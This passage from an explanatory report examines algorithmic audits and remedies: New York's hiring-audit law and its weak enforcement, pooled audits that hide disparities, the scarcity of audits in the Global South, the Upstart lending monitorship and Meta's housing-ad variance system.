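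For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because outsiders can't tell whether the rest use a tool the law covers. "Null compliance" is the study's term for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean either that an employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply.

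Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the evidence of any changes. An applicant who searches for an evening is unlikely to find the right audit.

The published audits probably show better results than a full set would, because an employer that sees a bad result can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and not publish the audit. In the reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

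Missing data can also make a ratio look better than it is. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women state their sex, and a tool selects 50 of the men and 42 of the women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 50 men and 50 women leave the question blank, and the tool selects 30 of the men and 15 of the women. The ratio for everyone is 0.71 (57/150 divided by 80/150), but the auditor can calculate only the 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues found that so much data was missing that many tools with acceptable results could be breaking the four-fifths rule.

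### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the report's finding that enforcement was "ineffective". According to a Comptroller newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

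*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports the Comptroller's figures. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The city had received two complaints in two years. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool reached the right place.

Two complaints do not show that applicants were content, because people who never learn that software rejected them cannot complain about it. A city that waits for complaints will therefore miss the employers that disclose least. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

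The city's knowledge of its own AI systems has a similar weakness, because it relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. The Comptroller criticised this in a later audit, covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual list contained a record number of tools.

### How a pooled audit hides a gap

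Even an employer that follows the New York law carefully can miss a large disparity. The law lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and a gap in one job can cancel out a gap in another. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (white applicants) |
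| Finance | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 (Black applicants) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 (Black applicants) |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures pass easily. A Black applicant who wants to work in finance gains nothing from a preference for Black applicants in warehouse hiring.

The pymetrics data showed a milder version of this. Across all positions, the company's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, in line with US hiring guidelines. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions were often popular, so they received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If both groups had been selected at the rate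 of the most selected group in those positions, about 41,000 more applications would have been recommended.

Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance, so the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 60% of all applicants had not stated it.

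The data cover one vendor from 2018 to 2022, and its games may behave differently from software that reads résumés. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they cannot say whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well. Their result justifies an investigation of these positions but does not prove that any employer broke the law.

An employer has good reason to ask its vendor for results by position. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". Vendors may be exposed too. In a case against the software company Workday, a federal judge has ruled that the law can treat a vendor as an employer if it does screening that its clients would otherwise do.

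Some harms are invisible to any single employer. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than chance would produce. In 42 cases, different companies were using the same model, so an applicant who failed at one would certainly fail at the other. An auditor hired by one employer will never see this pattern. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to watch for it, and suggest that legislators consider forcing vendors to give researchers access. They worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data voluntarily.

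### Fewer than twenty audits in a decade

New York has audits to criticise, but some regions have few or no published ones. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published audits and assessments by outsiders of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty in ten years, and between ten and fifteen on a strict definition, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

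Some audits are kept secret. Between 2019 and 2020 the two researchers' organisation, Eticas, audited a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk. The developers had chosen to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme away from the family, because the model predicted that outcome best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme.

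The government could cite a high score of 0.94, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated above one who was not. But at the threshold staff used, the model missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. False alarms were also common. About three children in 1,000 were separated, and the system flagged the 5% of children it ranked highest. Of a million children, it would flag 50,000, including about 2,200 of the 3,000 who were later separated, so more than 95% of the alerts would be for children who were not separated.

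Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the commissioning institutions never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone acted on its recommendations, but they assume the system is still scoring children.

They blame the shortage of audits on a lack of funding. They think people will learn to audit if someone pays for audits, and that the development banks and charities that fund many of these systems could require independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Their own record gives this some support. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the only fully published audit of its kind in Latin America, which found that a Brazilian hospital system tended to underestimate the risk to younger women. With German development funding, Eticas also assessed 13 systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and found practical improvements for each.

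Eticas did much of the work that the paper counts, and it would benefit if funders bought more audits. The paper's own cases also suggest that money alone is not enough. An international funder prompted the child welfare audit and secured broad access to the data, yet the public learned nothing for six years. Amnesty had money for its audit in Telangana but no access. A funder's contract would therefore need to guarantee access and publication as well as payment.

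### Should an audit question the system's purpose?

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that most audits start too late, after an organisation has chosen the system's objective. A model can treat groups equally while carrying out a policy that nobody should have automated. They call the result "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target, passes an audit and is presented to the public with the auditor's authority. Their standard example is the health risk score that predicted spending.

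They propose that every audit of an important system also answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the cost of errors?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

For the hiring screen, a New York audit would report a ratio of 0.6. The power test would also show that a product manager and a client chose to imitate past recruiters, that the client saves staff time while applicants bear the errors, and that a rejected woman has nobody to appeal to. An auditor can check most of these facts in contracts and minutes. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the test's questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, which would not require a new agency.

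The weak point of an audit is getting from findings to a remedy. An auditor can record that applicants had no say, but can't give them one. A hired auditor may also hesitate to tell a client that its product has no good reason to exist. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want affected communities to have standing to influence a system's objectives before launch, which goes well beyond auditing.

### What a remedy can repair

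Someone still has to correct a gap after it is found. The hiring screen in the earlier example rejected 26 women who would have done the job well. Retraining the model, or changing the threshold where the law allows it, may help the next group of applicants but won't get these 26 women an interview. A recruiter could reread all 70 rejected applications from women, but that helps only if the job is still open and the recruiter judges applicants better than the model did.

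Compensation can come later, but usually nobody can tell which of the rejected women deserve it. At the men's selection rate, 50 women would have got interviews instead of 30. If the company valued an interview at $700, it could divide the value of the 20 lost interviews among all 70 rejected women and pay each of them $200. The 20 who lost an interview would then get too little, and the company would also be paying 50 women who lost nothing. Withdrawing the screen stops its errors at once, but returns the decision to recruiters who may have biases of their own, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did.

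The company normally chooses among these remedies. In two American disputes outsiders had a formal part in the choice, with different powers.

### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart's lending platform uses a model to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, based partly on their education. In February 2020, a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that lenders' use of education data could make loans more expensive for graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, and several senators wrote to the company. In December 2020, Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor.

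Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the monitor would test whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group. If it did, the monitor would look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". The parties later disagreed about what that meant in practice.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race or sex. But the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate, and the monitor identified an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap. The alternative scored slightly worse on Upstart's measure of accuracy, so the question was whether that loss of accuracy mattered.

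The two sides could disagree about the same test results. In a hypothetical example, the existing model scores 80.0 for accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.8 either way, and the alternative scores 79.5. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79.5 lies within the existing model's likely range of 79.2 to 80.8. Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the models directly. Both models score the same applicants, so an unusual batch affects both results. The margin of error on the 0.5 difference might therefore be only 0.2, which would make the alternative clearly worse.

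Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is more accurate than the other, but it can't show whether a difference of 0.5 would matter to a lender, which was the monitor's point. Relman Colfax noted that some lenders tolerate a larger drop in accuracy before they rebuild a model, and that such a lender could hardly call a smaller drop unacceptable when accepting it would help Black applicants. Upstart answered that it needs the most accurate predictions possible because it relies on outside lenders and investors who are sensitive to small errors. The monitor's own estimates of the commercial effects were mixed.

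Upstart made the final decision, since the monitor could only recommend a model. The monitor admitted that a court might side with the company. It warned that a lender that accepts only alternatives exactly as accurate as its current model will rarely adopt any, and that the lender's testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart had also updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the particular alternative was already out of date.

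The company accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It now looks for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio falls below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. Before the testing began, it had also stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. Upstart offered its own method for finding fairer models and told the monitor that the method could bring substantial improvements, but the monitor did not verify this. Relman Colfax's final report gives no figure for how many more Black applicants have received loans because of the changes.

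The monitorship ended in March 2024, and the legal pressure behind it has since weakened. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required Upstart to research less discriminatory alternatives and report its test results. In July 2026 the bureau stopped interpreting the federal credit statute as covering disparate impact. BLDS, one of the firms on the monitor's team, is among those suing to overturn that change.

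### Meta's housing advertisements

The remedy for Meta's housing advertisements was binding. Advertisers on Facebook choose a target audience, but Meta's software decides who in that audience sees each advertisement. In June 2022 the US government accused the company of housing discrimination, partly because this software relied on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta settled within a week. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the company paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, gave up one targeting tool for housing and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The department's list of terms includes no compensation for people who never saw the advertisements.

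The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the two audiences. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but an advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is (10 + 10)/2 = 10%. When the variance grows, Meta's software changes how much it bids to show the advertisement to particular users.

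In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed that, for housing advertisements Meta shows at least 1,000 times, variance by sex must stay below 10% in 91.7% of cases, and variance by estimated race in 81%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the figures. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the government's consent. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Guidehouse receives only totals from Meta every four months and recalculates the results. It runs no advertisements of its own, so it has little means of checking whether the totals are right.

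Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the targets. Variance counts every showing of an advertisement, including repeats to the same person, so showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. The targets also give an advertisement shown a few times the same weight as one shown very often. In a sample of political advertisements, the 19% shown most often accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could exempt most showings and still meet its 81% target for race, though the researchers don't claim that it has done so.

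They then tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelling one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The 72 advertisements cost $20 each, or about $1,440 in total. In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the system's own results, which makes the system look somewhat more precise than it may be. Even so, advertisements for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women ended up with similar audiences.

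Meta's system achieved this equality, but with it switched on, advertisements on average reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less. The targets allow this because they limit the gap between groups but not the drop in total reach. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an advertiser's budget between groups instead reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did.

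Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where the legal targets don't apply. When the researchers labelled the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55–60% of its audience was Black, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with no label. The voluntary version therefore changed the audience much less than the court-enforced one.

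The government and Meta negotiated the targets, and people looking for homes had no formal part in choosing them. Audacy's *Meta changes ad algorithm system as part of DOJ settlement* quotes the Justice Department saying the court would have "ultimate authority" over disputes about the information Meta had to provide. Upstart's monitor had no court to settle such disputes.

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five verification reports. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since June 2026. Researchers could find out by buying the same pairs of advertisements again.
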